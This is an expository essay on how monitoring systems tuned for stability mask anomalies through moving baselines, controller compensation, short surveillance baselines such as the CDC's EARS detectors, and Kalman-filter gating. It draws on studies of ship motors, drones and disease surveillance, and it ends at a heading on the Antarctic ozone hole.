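# How systems optimised for stability suppress anomalies they cannot classify

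## What a monitoring system does and where a signal can be lost

A monitoring system compares measurements of a process with a model of normal, which is its current estimate of what those measurements look like when nothing is wrong. It raises an alarm when the two disagree. Power stations, aircraft, ships, hospitals and data centres all run such systems, often with a controller that keeps the process near a target. A model of normal that is just a level or range estimated from recent data is called a baseline. An anomaly is an observation that the model of normal does not explain, and its cause may be a fault, a bad reading or a real event that nobody foresaw.

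Designers usually tune these systems for steady output, few false alarms and a model that keeps up with changing conditions. The mechanisms that provide this stability can also hide an anomaly. The system may adjust its model until the odd reading looks normal, or adjust its control action until the reading goes away. Either change is silent adaptation if it removes the visible effect of an anomaly without alerting anyone. The result is masking, in which the system's own adaptation, compensation or filtering hides a cause that is still active.

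### The loop

A simple example is a tank of water with an electric heater and one temperature sensor. The heater runs at constant power, and the water normally settles at about 60 °C. Once a minute, the monitor predicts the next reading from its model of normal, say 60.0 °C, and then takes the reading, say 60.8 °C. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted one, here +0.8 °C. The monitor raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, so with a threshold of 1.5 °C this reading raises no alarm. The monitor then updates its model, for instance by moving the expected temperature a twentieth of the way towards the reading, to 60.04 °C. If the reading had been 58.0 °C, the residual would have been −2.0 °C, and the monitor would have sounded an alarm or perhaps switched something off.

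In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2025) built nearly this loop for the electric motors that drive ships, using 162 years of measurements from 45 motors. Their model of normal predicts the temperature of a motor's windings from its power, speed, torque and cooling. The program subtracts the prediction from the measured temperature, corrects the residual for lasting changes in the motor, and raises an alarm once the corrected residual has been large enough for long enough.

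Every threshold is a trade-off between false alarms, where no real event has occurred, and missed events, where a real event raises no alarm. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) notes that random disturbances make some of both inevitable. Suppose the random error of the tank's sensor has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so that the 1.5 °C threshold sits at three standard deviations. A tutorial, *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), gives a false-alarm rate of 0.3% at that setting, or about four false alarms a day at one reading a minute. At two standard deviations, the rate is 4.6%, or about 66 a day.

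The tutorial's name for the remaining 99.7%, "detection probability", is misleading because the figure is the share of healthy readings that stay inside the threshold. The chance of catching a fault depends on the fault's size. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve, a leak that cools the tank by 1 °C pushes only about one reading in six past the threshold. Engineers may not start from such percentages at all. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026), which compares a real heating and flow rig with a computer simulation of it, uses a threshold that the engineers tuned by hand, partly from the precision of the sensors.

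A monitor can also model normal behaviour by learning to reproduce the data it receives. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that do this from models that predict the next value. For example, the monitor might take the last hour of tank temperatures, compress them into a few numbers and rebuild the hour from those numbers. The reconstruction error is the difference between the input and the model's reconstruction. A model that has learned ordinary hours usually rebuilds them well and strange ones badly, so the error can serve as an anomaly score, which the monitor compares with a threshold as it would a residual.

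### Where an unexplained signal disappears

When a detector in an industrial plant misses an attack, the missing alarm reveals little about which part of the loop failed. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, separate three possibilities: the model of normal is out of date, the predictor's residuals barely react to the attack, or the scoring and alarm rules make poor use of residuals that do react. Their scheme runs only from residual to alarm, so it leaves out what happens to a reading before it is compared with the prediction and to an alarm after it is raised. With those stages included, a signal can be lost in at least seven places. One example can illustrate them all, in which a valve sticks and cold water leaks into the tank.

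Readings that show the leak may never be compared with the baseline. Many systems put incoming data through a plausibility check, and a check that treats a fall of 4 °C in one minute as physically impossible will discard the reading and repeat the last good one. If the readings pass the check, the baseline can still shift toward them and hide the leak. Under the update rule above, a leak that cools the water by 1 °C an hour keeps the residual near a third of a degree, well inside the threshold, for as long as the cooling lasts, even once the water is 10 °C colder.

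A controller can remove the deviation itself. If the tank has a thermostat, the heater works harder and the temperature stays at 60 °C despite the leak. A classifier may detect the leak but mislabel it. If its only labels are "heater fault", "sensor fault" and "lid open", it assigns the leak to whichever fault it most resembles. If that is "lid open", the operator checks the lid instead of looking for a leak.

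The event can also be lost in a prediction model. A model trained for low average error over thousands of ordinary days will forecast close to 60 °C for tomorrow too, and the rare day with a stuck valve hardly changes that forecast. The signal can also be lost if the cold reading crashes the monitoring program and a second program restarts it without anyone receiving a report of the crash. Finally, the alarm may not sound when the residual crosses the threshold, because an operator muted it last month after it rang at every refill.

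After some of these losses, an investigator can still reconstruct the event. A muted alarm leaves a large residual in the log, and a heater running harder than usual shows up in the electricity use. But a discarded reading can't be recovered unless the filter stores a copy.

### Why an anomaly and a drift look alike at first

Moving the baseline is sometimes the right response. Drift is a lasting change in what is normal, and a monitor that ignores it will compare today's process with last year's. But drift and an anomaly can look the same at first. If the tank's readings fall by 1.8 °C at noon, cold water may be leaking in, or a technician may have moved the sensor nearer the inlet, where the water is always a little cooler. If the sensor was moved, the change is harmless and the readings will stay at the new level for years.

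At one minute past noon, the recorded numbers are the same in both histories. Any rule that uses only those numbers, however complex, must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Later readings, a maintenance log, a second sensor or an on-site check may show which history occurred.

Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call this the drift-anomaly ambiguity and regard it as inherent wherever drift and anomalies coexist. One of their examples is a heart trace from someone who goes from standing to running. The normal rhythm changes, the transition has features of both the old and new patterns, and an arrhythmia can occur during it. An anomaly that keeps coming back can also look like the start of a new normal pattern, and neural networks that forecast from recent history can unintentionally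 adapt to it. The opposite mistake is to flag normal data as anomalous. At Wabush in Newfoundland, heavy rain is frequent for a short spell every summer but rare over the year as a whole, so methods that define normal by overall frequency flag an ordinary August.

Standard statistical software has the same limit. IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, part of the manual for a library of numerical routines, describes an algorithm by Chen and Liu that sorts outliers into four types, including temporary changes and lasting shifts in level. The algorithm cannot determine an outlier's type if the outlier is the last observation in the series.

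In practice, engineers add the assumption that faults develop faster than drifts. Tveten and Stakkeland treat a large rise in the residuals over a few hours as a fault, and a smaller change in either direction as a drift if it lasts more than a day. Their test for drift multiplies the average residual since some earlier moment by the square root of the number of readings since then. An offset of 7 °C lasting one hour therefore gets the same score as an offset of 1 °C lasting 49 hours, so they consider only starting moments far enough back. They also leave a gap, called a guard band, between the newest data and the data used for the correction, because in the worst case the correction would absorb a real fault and mask it. The assumption is reasonable for an overheating motor, but a fault that developed over several days would meet their definition of a drift.

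### The case for smoothing

A monitor that never adapts can also miss faults, as the ship motors show. Maintenance work had altered the cooling on several ships, and in one case the residuals settled around −7 °C. Tveten and Stakkeland explain why the direction of such a shift matters. If new fans cool less well than the old ones, every residual rises and healthy motors set off alarms. If the new fans cool better, the model predicts a higher temperature than a healthy motor now reaches, and an overheating motor must make up that difference before its residual turns positive. They call this second effect blinding.

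They measured both effects by inserting 1,000 simulated overheating events into the recorded data for each type of drift. Where the drift had made the motors run cooler, the unadapted monitor missed 68 events and the two adaptive versions missed 30 each. Where the motors ran hotter, the unadapted monitor raised 189 false alarms, against 4 and 10 for the adaptive ones. In that case, however, the adaptive monitors missed 95 events and the unadapted one 58. Tveten and Stakkeland still judge adaptation highly beneficial, if not essential, partly because frequent false alarms create a high risk that crews will ignore the alarms altogether.

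A stale model can do far worse than that. Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on recordings from a water-treatment testbed, with the threshold set to flag 1% of normal readings. On later normal operation, four of the five flagged about 80%, too many for any control room to work with.

Constant updating does not solve the problem, however. When Shi and colleagues let one detector refit its model of normal every hour, the model partly learned to treat a ten-hour attack as normal. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random moment under attack as more abnormal than a random normal moment, so guessing would score 0.5. Over fifteen pairings of detector and dataset, the average score was 0.751 with no updating, 0.759 with constant updating, and 0.809 with updating only where a preliminary check found the old model badly out of date. That check used the whole recording,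 including data that a live monitor would not yet have, so 0.809 shows what well-timed updates could achieve rather than how a working product performs.

Parrino and colleagues reached a less favourable result for self-updating monitors. They compared ten of them with nineteen other methods on 17 collections of real data, and in most settings methods with a fixed model did significantly better. The gap narrowed on recordings with clear drift but did not reverse. Part of the gap probably has little to do with updating, because many published self-updating methods assess each reading in isolation and so miss anomalies that only a sequence reveals. The two results are compatible because adapting helps when normal conditions have really changed but does harm when a monitor adapts by default.

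### Bainbridge on camouflaged failure

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how a controller can mask a failure. She observes that sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to identify. Gradual ones are harder because automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the change in the variable, so "trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control". In the tank with a thermostat, the heater makes up the loss as the leak grows, and the temperature holds at 60 °C until the heater reaches full power. The temperature then falls, and the heater has no spare power to stop it.

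Bainbridge concluded that the automatic equipment should itself monitor variables for unusual movement. In the tank, it would monitor heater power, a measure of control effort, or how hard the controller is working to hold its target. She also concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Engineers of the time listed graceful degradation, a gradual decline in performance under stress, among the advantages of people over machines, but she argued that nobody should try to build it into computers, because it makes a failure harder to notice.

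Her case rests on the limits of human attention. She cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators therefore need automatic help to notice rare events that require a quick response, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", although she adds that a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. A display that is ideal for normal conditions can also camouflage the development of abnormal ones.

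Bainbridge offered an argument without an experiment, but later engineering work describes the same mechanism. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states that feedback generally weakens the visible effect of a fault and so makes it harder to detect. The detectors in that study, which also received the controller's output, still found all three faults that the experimenters introduced.

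The closest thing to a direct test used drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut pieces off propeller blades and made 247 flights at 0%, 10% and 15% damage. At 10%, the drone followed its course almost exactly as an undamaged one did because the controller compensated for the damage. At 15%, it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it consistently lost control.

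The damage was detectable earlier in the rotor speeds. The team measured how closely each rotor-speed reading resembled the one before it, which tends to increase when a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A value from a flight with 10% damage exceeded one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, it did so 76% of the time. The signal is faint at 10% damage, and it can't be used to tell which part has failed or how close the drone is to the limit. Detecting a change also requires a record of the healthy drone for comparison, so a drone that was already close to instability when that record began could lose control before the signal shifted.

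## Baselines that learn from the anomalies they should detect

The damage to the drone's propellers was visible only by comparison with a record of the undamaged drone. Many monitors keep no such record and instead estimate what is normal from recent readings, so an anomaly that lasts long enough becomes part of the baseline used to detect it. The updating rule determines how fast this happens, and for the common rules the speed can be calculated in a few lines of algebra.

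### How a moving baseline follows a fault

In the heated tank, the monitor moved its expected temperature a twentieth of the way towards each new reading. The general form of that rule is the exponentially weighted baseline:

b(t) = (1 − α) b(t−1) + α x(t)

Here x(t) is the reading at step t, b(t) is the baseline after the monitor includes that reading, and α is the weight of the newest reading, 0.05 in the tank. Each later step multiplies a reading's influence on the baseline by 1 − α. The monitor compares each reading with the previous baseline, so the residual is x(t) − b(t−1).

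Suppose the readings begin to rise by r at every step. Each step adds r to the residual, and each update removes a fraction α of it. The residual grows until the amount removed, α times the residual, equals r. It then stays at r/α for as long as the rise continues, and the baseline climbs at the same speed as the readings, a fixed distance behind them.

With α = 0.05, the residual settles at 20r. If the threshold is 3 standard deviations of the sensor's noise, a rise of 0.14 standard deviations per step produces an average residual of 2.8, just too small to trigger an alarm. After 200 steps the readings have risen 28 standard deviations, and the average residual is still 2.8. A fall behaves in the same way. In the tank, where a standard deviation is 0.5 °C and a step is a minute, a fall at this rate corresponds to a leak that cools the water by 4.2 °C an hour. After 200 minutes the water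 is 14 °C colder, and the baseline has fallen to within 1.4 °C of it.

These residuals are averages, and individual readings vary around them. When the average residual is 2.8, random error pushes about four readings in ten past the threshold, so a real monitor would soon sound an alarm. A slower drift is much harder to detect. At 0.02 standard deviations per step, the residual averages 0.4, and about one reading in 180 crosses the threshold, compared with one in 330 when nothing is wrong. To catch the drift, an operator would have to notice that stray alarms had become somewhat more frequent. The readings still move by the same 28 standard deviations, but over 1,400 steps, a little under a day in the tank.

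A smaller α lets the monitor detect slower faults. The steepest slope whose average residual stays within the threshold is α times the threshold, so cutting α from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers that slope from 0.15 to 0.015 standard deviations per step. However, the monitor then takes ten times as long to adapt to a harmless change, such as a technician moving a sensor.

A sudden, lasting jump does show up, but only briefly. If the readings jump by an amount s, the first residual is s, and each further step multiplies it by 1 − α. With α = 0.05, it halves about every 13.5 steps. Leaving noise aside, a leak that cools the tank by 2 °C at once would raise an alarm for six readings, and then the alarm would stop. An hour later the residual is below 0.1 °C, and the panel shows nothing wrong. If a plumber then fixes the leak, the temperature jumps back up by 2 °C and the alarm sounds again, although the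 tank is now working properly.

People who can influence the readings can deliberately exploit this gradual adaptation, so the updating rule is a security matter as well as a statistical one.

### A week of counts as the baseline

The problem is sharper in disease surveillance because recent data often supply both the baseline and the threshold. Health agencies count how many people report symptoms such as fever or cough each day, before any laboratory has confirmed a cause, and look for unusual rises. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does this with a set of detectors called the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas for its three basic detectors, C1, C2 and C3.

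C1 computes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts. Today's score is the number of standard deviations by which today's count exceeds that mean, and a score above 3 raises an alarm. C2 does the same but skips the two days before today, as a guard band, and uses the seven days before those. C3 subtracts 1 from each of the last three days' C2 scores, drops any negative results and adds up the rest. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 2, so several moderately high days can trigger it even if none of them would trigger C2.

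C1's weakness appears on the second day of an outbreak. Take a baseline of six days with the same count and one outbreak day with δ extra cases. The mean is δ/7 above the ordinary count. The outbreak day lies 6δ/7 above that mean, and each of the other six days lies δ/7 below it, so the squared deviations add up to 6δ²/7. Dividing by 6, as the formula for a sample standard deviation requires, and taking the square root gives δ/√7. If the second day also has δ extra cases, it lies 6δ/7 above the mean, and its score is

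(6δ/7) ÷ (δ/√7) = 6/√7 ≈ 2.27

The size of the outbreak has cancelled out, so ten extra cases give the same score as ten thousand, and that score is below 3. Ordinary variation among the other six days lowers it further. For example, suppose a clinic usually sees ten fever cases a day, with a standard deviation of 2. If 40 patients arrive one day, C1 gives a score of 15. If 40 arrive the next day too, the score is about 2.2 and C1 raises no alarm. The clinic would need 49 patients on the second day to cross the threshold.

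The guard band in C2 delays this effect. On the second and third days of an outbreak, the baseline still contains only days from before the outbreak. On the fourth day, the first outbreak day enters the baseline, and an equally high count scores 2.27, as it did on the second day under C1. The table shows a large outbreak that adds the same number of cases every day to an otherwise flat series.

| Day of outbreak | C1 | C2 | C3 |
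|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 2 | 2.27 | alarm | alarm |
| 3 | 1.46 | alarm | alarm |
| 4 | 1.07 | 2.27 | alarm |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.46 | alarm |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 1.80 |

A steady climb defeats C1 and C2 more thoroughly. When counts have risen by the same number every day for long enough to fill the baseline, today's count is six daily rises above the mean in C2 and four in C1. The standard deviation of seven evenly spaced counts is 2.16 daily rises, so the scores are 2.78 for C2 and 1.85 for C1 at any slope. An exponentially weighted baseline with a fixed threshold raises an alarm when the slope is steep enough. In C1 and C2, however, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the slope, so they can detect the climb only in its first days. C3 does better because three successive C2 scores of 2.78 add up to 5.3 after the subtraction.

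### Longer baselines and cleaner ones

Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, describe the two-day gap as standard practice for C2, intended to keep the upswing of an outbreak out of the baseline. They say the EARS detectors spread so widely because they are simple and look back only nine days, so they need no separate seasonal correction. But a seven-day baseline is too short to give a stable mean and standard deviation, so the count that triggers an alarm can vary widely within a short period.

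Tokars's team tested repairs to C2 on real daily counts from 308 US Defense Department facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments. They added artificial cases to single days and set each version of the detector to raise an alert on 1% of days. The original C2 detected 40.6% of the additions in the military data and 40.2% in the hospital data. The best versions detected 82.0% and 64.8%. They used 28 days of history, adjusted for total visits and set a minimum standard deviation of 1. In the military data, where weekends are quiet, the best version also treated weekdays and weekends separately. With the minimum and the visit adjustment already in place, lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised detection from 70.8% to 79.4% in the military data and from 53.6% to 64.8% in the hospital data.

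Because each artificial outbreak lasted one day, this test did not measure contamination. Algebraically, a long baseline should help with contamination too. If one of the n baseline days is an outbreak day, an equally high next day scores (n − 1)/√n. That exceeds 3 only if n is at least 11, and for 28 days it is 5.1. A C1 with a 28-day baseline would raise alarms for the first three days of a large, constant outbreak, and a two-day guard band would extend that to five.

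Dórea, McEwen and colleagues (2013), in *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data*, measured contamination directly. Using daily counts of cattle test requests at a laboratory in Ontario, they simulated 100 years of requests for one virus, with two outbreaks in each year. Each outbreak lasted two weeks at three times the usual level, and the second began ten days after the first ended, while the first was still recent history. Between the first outbreak and the second, the share of outbreak days that raised an alarm fell by 24.3% for a control chart that compares each day with the previous 50 days, despite its ten-day guard band; by 14.9% for a chart based on an exponentially weighted average; and by 8.8% for a forecasting method with two years of history and a five-day gap.

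Their remedy was to clean the baseline as the data arrived. When a day raised an alarm, the program stored that day's alarm limit in the baseline instead of the actual count. This cut the losses to 12.6%, 6.2% and 3%. But the cleaning reaches only the days that the detector has already flagged, so a rise that stays under the limit still enters the baseline in full. Storing the limit also lets the baseline creep upwards during a long run of alarms. That is useful if the change is permanent, but in a long outbreak it leads to the same masking more slowly.

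Noufaily and colleagues compared EARS with two methods that Public Health England was using at the time. RAMMIE fits all available history and allows for the day of the week, the month and public holidays. Farrington Flexible usually fits the last five years, and gives less weight to any past week with a count far above the fitted value, which reduces the effect of old outbreaks on the baseline. The team simulated 16 kinds of daily series, each seven years long, to represent the more than 12,000 that the agency checked every day. They then added outbreaks of four sizes.

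Among the versions that raised no alarm on more than 90% of ordinary days, Farrington Flexible raised alarms on the largest share of outbreak days and had the fewest false alarms. RAMMIE was the most likely to detect an outbreak at some point, and typically did so two to three days earlier. EARS led on none of these measures. The short outbreaks occurred only in the last 49 weeks of each series, which favoured methods that use a long history, because most of that history contained none. EARS remains useful where an agency has only a few weeks of data.

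### What adaptation gains and costs in ship motors

Disease counts show how an adaptive baseline can absorb the event it should detect. The ship-motor study by Tveten and Stakkeland also measured what happens without adaptation, so it allows a comparison between the risks of adapting and not adapting. All the lasting shifts in their recordings were towards cooler motors. They created an upward scenario by reversing the sign of each shift, and a scenario without drift by removing the shifts. They then simulated 1,000 faults per scenario. In each fault, one spot in the windings warms by 0.62 °C a minute until it reaches 145 °C, which counts as failure, and one randomly chosen sensor registers the heat with a delay of up to 17 minutes. The rate and the delay come from a single real overheating event that was close to the worst case.

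Tveten and Stakkeland compared four monitors. The simplest raises an alarm when the temperature reaches 130 °C. The other three use the residuals and differ in how they handle drift. One makes no correction. Another waits until a test detects a lasting shift and then subtracts the average residual over 6.7 hours. The last continuously subtracts an exponentially weighted average of past residuals with a half-life of eight hours. They tuned all the alarm thresholds to produce five false alarms on a separate set of healthy data, or about one every 11 years of operation.

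| Drift | Monitor | False alarms | Missed faults | Median minutes left before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | No correction | 4 | 68 | 48 |
| Downward | Correction after a detected shift | 9 | 30 | 56 |
| Downward | Continuous correction | 4 | 30 | 56 |
| Downward | Fixed limit | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| None | No correction | 13 | 66 | 49 |
| None | Correction after a detected shift | 9 | 61 | 49 |
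| None | Continuous correction | 4 | 57 | 49 |
| None | Fixed limit | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Upward | No correction | 189 | 58 | 49 |
| Upward | Correction after a detected shift | 10 | 95 | 42 |
| Upward | Continuous correction | 4 | 95 | 42 |
| Upward | Fixed limit | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Blinding delays the alarm after a downward drift because the alarm score starts to grow only when a residual exceeds 15 °C. If the residuals have settled at −7 °C, a winding must overheat by 22 °C before the score starts to grow. At 0.62 °C a minute, the extra 7 °C takes 11 minutes. The measured delay was similar. After downward drift, the uncorrected monitor took a median of 82 minutes to detect a fault, compared with 73 for the corrected ones.

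After an upward drift, the offset has the opposite effect and brings every fault closer to triggering an alarm. The uncorrected monitor then detected faults after 65 minutes instead of 72 and missed fewer of them. But the offset also brings harmless warm spells closer to triggering an alarm. The test data cover about 67 years of motor operation, so 189 false alarms amount to almost three per motor per year, or about one every six weeks on a ship with three motors.

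Correcting for the drift removes the head start, but the correction is not the only cause of the 95 missed faults. A motor that runs hotter is closer to 145 °C when the fault begins, so it fails sooner and leaves the monitor less time to detect the fault. The corrected monitors took 72 or 73 minutes to detect a fault in all three scenarios, but the time left before failure fell from 56 minutes in the cooler motors to 49 without drift and 42 in the hotter ones. Missed faults rose from 30 to about 60 to 95.

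The fixed limit missed nothing, but the test almost guaranteed that, because every artificial fault climbs to 145 °C and spends 24 minutes above 130 °C on the way, longer than the longest sensor delay. Its main drawback is the short warning, typically 15 minutes, compared with 42 to 56 for the corrected monitors. Tveten and Stakkeland add that nobody could have set the limit as low as 130 °C without detailed knowledge of how these motors had run. They suggest using both kinds of monitor, with the residuals providing the early warning.

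Both corrections include a lag parameter, set to four hours. In the continuous correction, the lag is the width of the guard band, so only residuals at least four hours old can influence the correction. The real fault took about two hours from onset to failure, so a fault of that kind would be over before any of its readings reached the continuous correction. Even without the lag, the eight-hour half-life would offer some protection against a fault this fast, because the average would absorb only about 6 °C of the 74 °C by which a winding warms in two hours.

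The r/α result shows the limit of what the continuous correction can protect against. If that correction is an ordinary exponentially weighted average with an eight-hour half-life and a four-hour lag, a winding that warms by less than about 1 °C an hour never pushes its corrected residual to 15 °C. The correction rises with the fault, so the score never starts to grow. The fixed limit would still catch the fault at 130 °C because it does not change with the data. A frozen reference model beside the adaptive one has the same advantage.

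### Updates that use only normal data

Guard bands and cleaning assume that adaptation does harm because anomalies get into the data the monitor learns from. If that were the only problem, a monitor that learned only from normal data would be safe. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detectors that use reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

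Mao and colleagues combined nine benchmark collections with four settings of the learning algorithm and five random starting points, which gave 180 combinations. For each one, they ran three copies of the same trained detector. The frozen copy never changed. The self-selecting copy kept learning during use from readings whose reconstruction error was below a fixed cut-off. The label-guided copy learned only from readings that the benchmark labels as normal, which kept known anomalies out of its updates. A working monitor could not do this because it would need the labels in advance. The researchers then measured how well each copy ranked anomalies above normal readings, on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted an improvement of more than half a point over the frozen copy as a clear gain.

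The self-selecting copy made a clear gain in only 27 of the 180 settings, while the label-guided copy did so in those 27 and 63 more. In those 63, the choice of data was evidently part of the problem. A cut-off on the reconstruction error can let in anomalies that score low and shut out the normal readings that have changed most, which the detector needs to learn. In the remaining 90 settings, even updates with labelled normal data brought no clear gain, and in 75 of the 180 the label-guided copy was at least slightly worse than the frozen one.

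The effects varied widely between collections. Label-guided updating improved the ranking by 45 points on average on data from the 2018 GECCO competition, but made it almost 9 points worse on Daphnet, a collection of recordings from sensors worn by people with Parkinson's disease. It had almost no effect on two sets of spacecraft data. Nine collections are a small sample, and settings that share a collection tend to agree. Mao and colleagues estimate that the true share of settings without a clear gain from either kind of updating could be between 19% and 81%. The labels may also be wrong in places, although moderate changes to them did not alter most of the results.

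In all 180 settings, the updates achieved their immediate aim of reducing the reconstruction error on the normal readings that the detector had just learned from. But detection depends on the gap between the scores of normal and anomalous readings. If an update also helps the detector reconstruct anomalies, their scores fall too and the ranking can get worse. Mao and colleagues found larger gains where updating lowered the scores of the most suspicious-looking normal readings more than it lowered the scores of the least conspicuous anomalies. That pattern held mainly between collections and was weak within them, so engineers cannot yet use it to choose settings.

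### Attempts to separate drift from anomalies

Some recent methods require evidence that a change is genuine before they adapt to it. AnDri, a method by Park and colleagues, uses repetition as that evidence. It cuts a series of measurements into short overlapping stretches and compares each one with stored normal patterns, such as weekday and weekend traffic. A pattern is active if it has matched recent stretches often enough. The anomaly score of a new stretch is its distance from the nearest active pattern, so typical Sunday traffic scores high in the middle of a working week.

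When no stored pattern fits the recent data, AnDri searches those data for a group of similar stretches that lie close together in time. It stores the group as a new pattern if the group is large enough and differs from every existing pattern. Otherwise the unexplained stretches keep the maximum anomaly score. AnDri keeps old patterns, so it can reactivate last summer's rainfall pattern without learning it again. A brief match is not enough to activate a stored pattern. In road traffic data from California, three separate anomalies resembled a pattern that was inactive at the time, but none matched it for long enough to activate it.

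Park and colleagues compared the live version of AnDri with six other methods on six datasets. On the four with a single measured variable, AnDri had a 0.77 to 0.96 chance of rating a random anomalous moment above a random normal one, while the best competitor on each had a 0.64 to 0.84 chance. On the two with many variables, AnDri roughly equalled the best competitor. Turning these rankings into alarms was harder. The common F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, AnDri's average F1 on the four single-variable datasets was between 0.27 and 0.52.

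The minimum group size determines which mistakes AnDri makes. If it is too large, AnDri treats short but normal patterns as anomalies. When Park and colleagues set it very low, AnDri accepted short spells of abnormal rain as normal at a weather station with frequent heavy rainfall. A fault that repeats often enough will also pass as a new normal pattern, because the test checks only for repetition. AnDri can wait for more readings before it reports a score, which removes some false alarms at the start of a real drift but delays the warning of a real fault.

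Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, rely on the detector's confidence instead. Their method, RTTAD, works on tables of separate records, such as medical measurements, and needs the whole batch of new records at once, so in this form it does not suit a live monitor. It scores every new record with the trained detector and selects the most clearly normal and most clearly anomalous ones, setting aside the doubtful ones. It then updates the detector to lower the reconstruction error on the apparently normal records and keep it high on the suspected anomalies. The updated detector scores the batch again, and the cycle repeats until too few confident cases remain.

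RTTAD averaged 0.841 across 15 collections for ranking anomalies above normal records, against 0.807 for the best of 15 other methods. Huang and colleagues produced the shifts artificially, by training the detector only on the largest cluster of normal records and testing it on the other clusters too. The results were uneven, and on a collection of handwritten digits RTTAD scored 0.10 against the best competitor's 0.56 on a second measure, which emphasises the accuracy of the highest-ranked records. A likely weakness is that the first selection depends on the old detector. If that detector scores a harmless new kind of record as clearly anomalous, the update pushes the record further from normal, while a real anomaly scored as clearly normal becomes part of what the detector learns as normal.

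*Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents DyMETER, a method for detecting anomalies in data that arrive continuously. It keeps a detector trained on historical data and adds a small classifier that estimates how uncertain it is whether each new input belongs to a familiar situation. If the uncertainty is high, another network adjusts the detector for that input. The alarm threshold also moves with recent scores, which Zhu and colleagues justify with the example of large card payments, which are ordinary during the holidays and suspicious at other times. But a new kind of fault is also unfamiliar, so high uncertainty can be a reason both to adapt the detector and to raise an alarm. DyMETER therefore also includes the uncertainty in the anomaly score.

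## Data filters that reject what the model cannot fit

A data filter can hide an anomaly by discarding the reading before it changes anything, whereas an adaptive baseline absorbs the anomaly instead. Filters are useful because sensors stick, radio links garble numbers and people swap digits. But they usually test a reading by its distance from the model's prediction, so they can reject a correct reading of something new as easily as a garbled one.

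### Weighing a prediction against a measurement

Many systems keep a running estimate of a quantity that they can't measure exactly, such as the position of a ship. At each step, a program called an estimator predicts the value, takes a measurement and settles on a figure between the two. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator in navigation and control, works this way. How far the estimate moves depends on the standard deviations of the two errors, σp for the prediction and σm for the measurement:

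weight = σp² / (σp² + σm²)

new estimate = prediction + weight × (measurement − prediction)

In an invented example, the prediction is 300 with a standard deviation of 20, and the measurement is 180 with a standard deviation of 10. The measurement's weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The residual is −120, so the estimate moves down by 96, to 204.

The weight does not depend on the size of the residual. Holm (2014) points out in *Variational Quality Control*, a training lecture for weather forecasters, that this follows from assuming that errors follow a bell curve. A garbled reading of 0 would therefore get the same weight of 0.8 and pull the estimate down to 60.

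A gate prevents this by discarding any measurement too far from the prediction. If both standard deviations are right, the residual should have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4. A gate at three standard deviations accepts readings within 67 of the prediction. The reading of 180 is 5.4 standard deviations away, so the gate rejects it and the estimate stays at 300. If the reading was garbled, the gate has prevented an error of 96. If the true value is 180, the estimate is now wrong by 120, when it would have been wrong by 24 without the gate.

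An overconfident prediction makes the filter discount new readings even more. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20, the weight falls to 0.2, and even without a gate the estimate moves only to 276. The gate also narrows to 34 on either side of the prediction. An estimator's standard deviation can easily fall this low if its designer assumed that the quantity never changes. If each reading has a standard deviation of 10, the average of four readings has a standard deviation of 5, and the average of a hundred has a standard deviation of 1.

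The larger danger is filter lock-out, in which the estimator keeps rejecting the readings that could correct it. A rejected reading leaves the prediction at 300, so if the true value has fallen to 180, the next correct reading is just as far away and is rejected too. If the gate has a fixed width, the estimate stays at 300 indefinitely. Without a gate, even the overconfident estimator would recover. If its standard deviation stayed at 5, each reading would close a fifth of the gap, and after six readings the estimate would be within 32 of the true value.

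Designers can reduce the risk by making the prediction less certain after each step without an accepted reading. Suppose σp² starts at 400 and grows by 100 a step. After 11 steps the gate has widened to 120, and the filter begins to accept correct readings. This works only if the true value stays near 180. If it keeps falling by 5 a step, it never comes within the gate, because the gap grows in proportion to time while the gate eventually grows only with the square root of time.

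A second sensor can also make lock-out worse. If it is stuck at 300, its readings pass the gate, so the prediction stays wrong and the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty stays low. The gate then continues to reject the working sensor's readings.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

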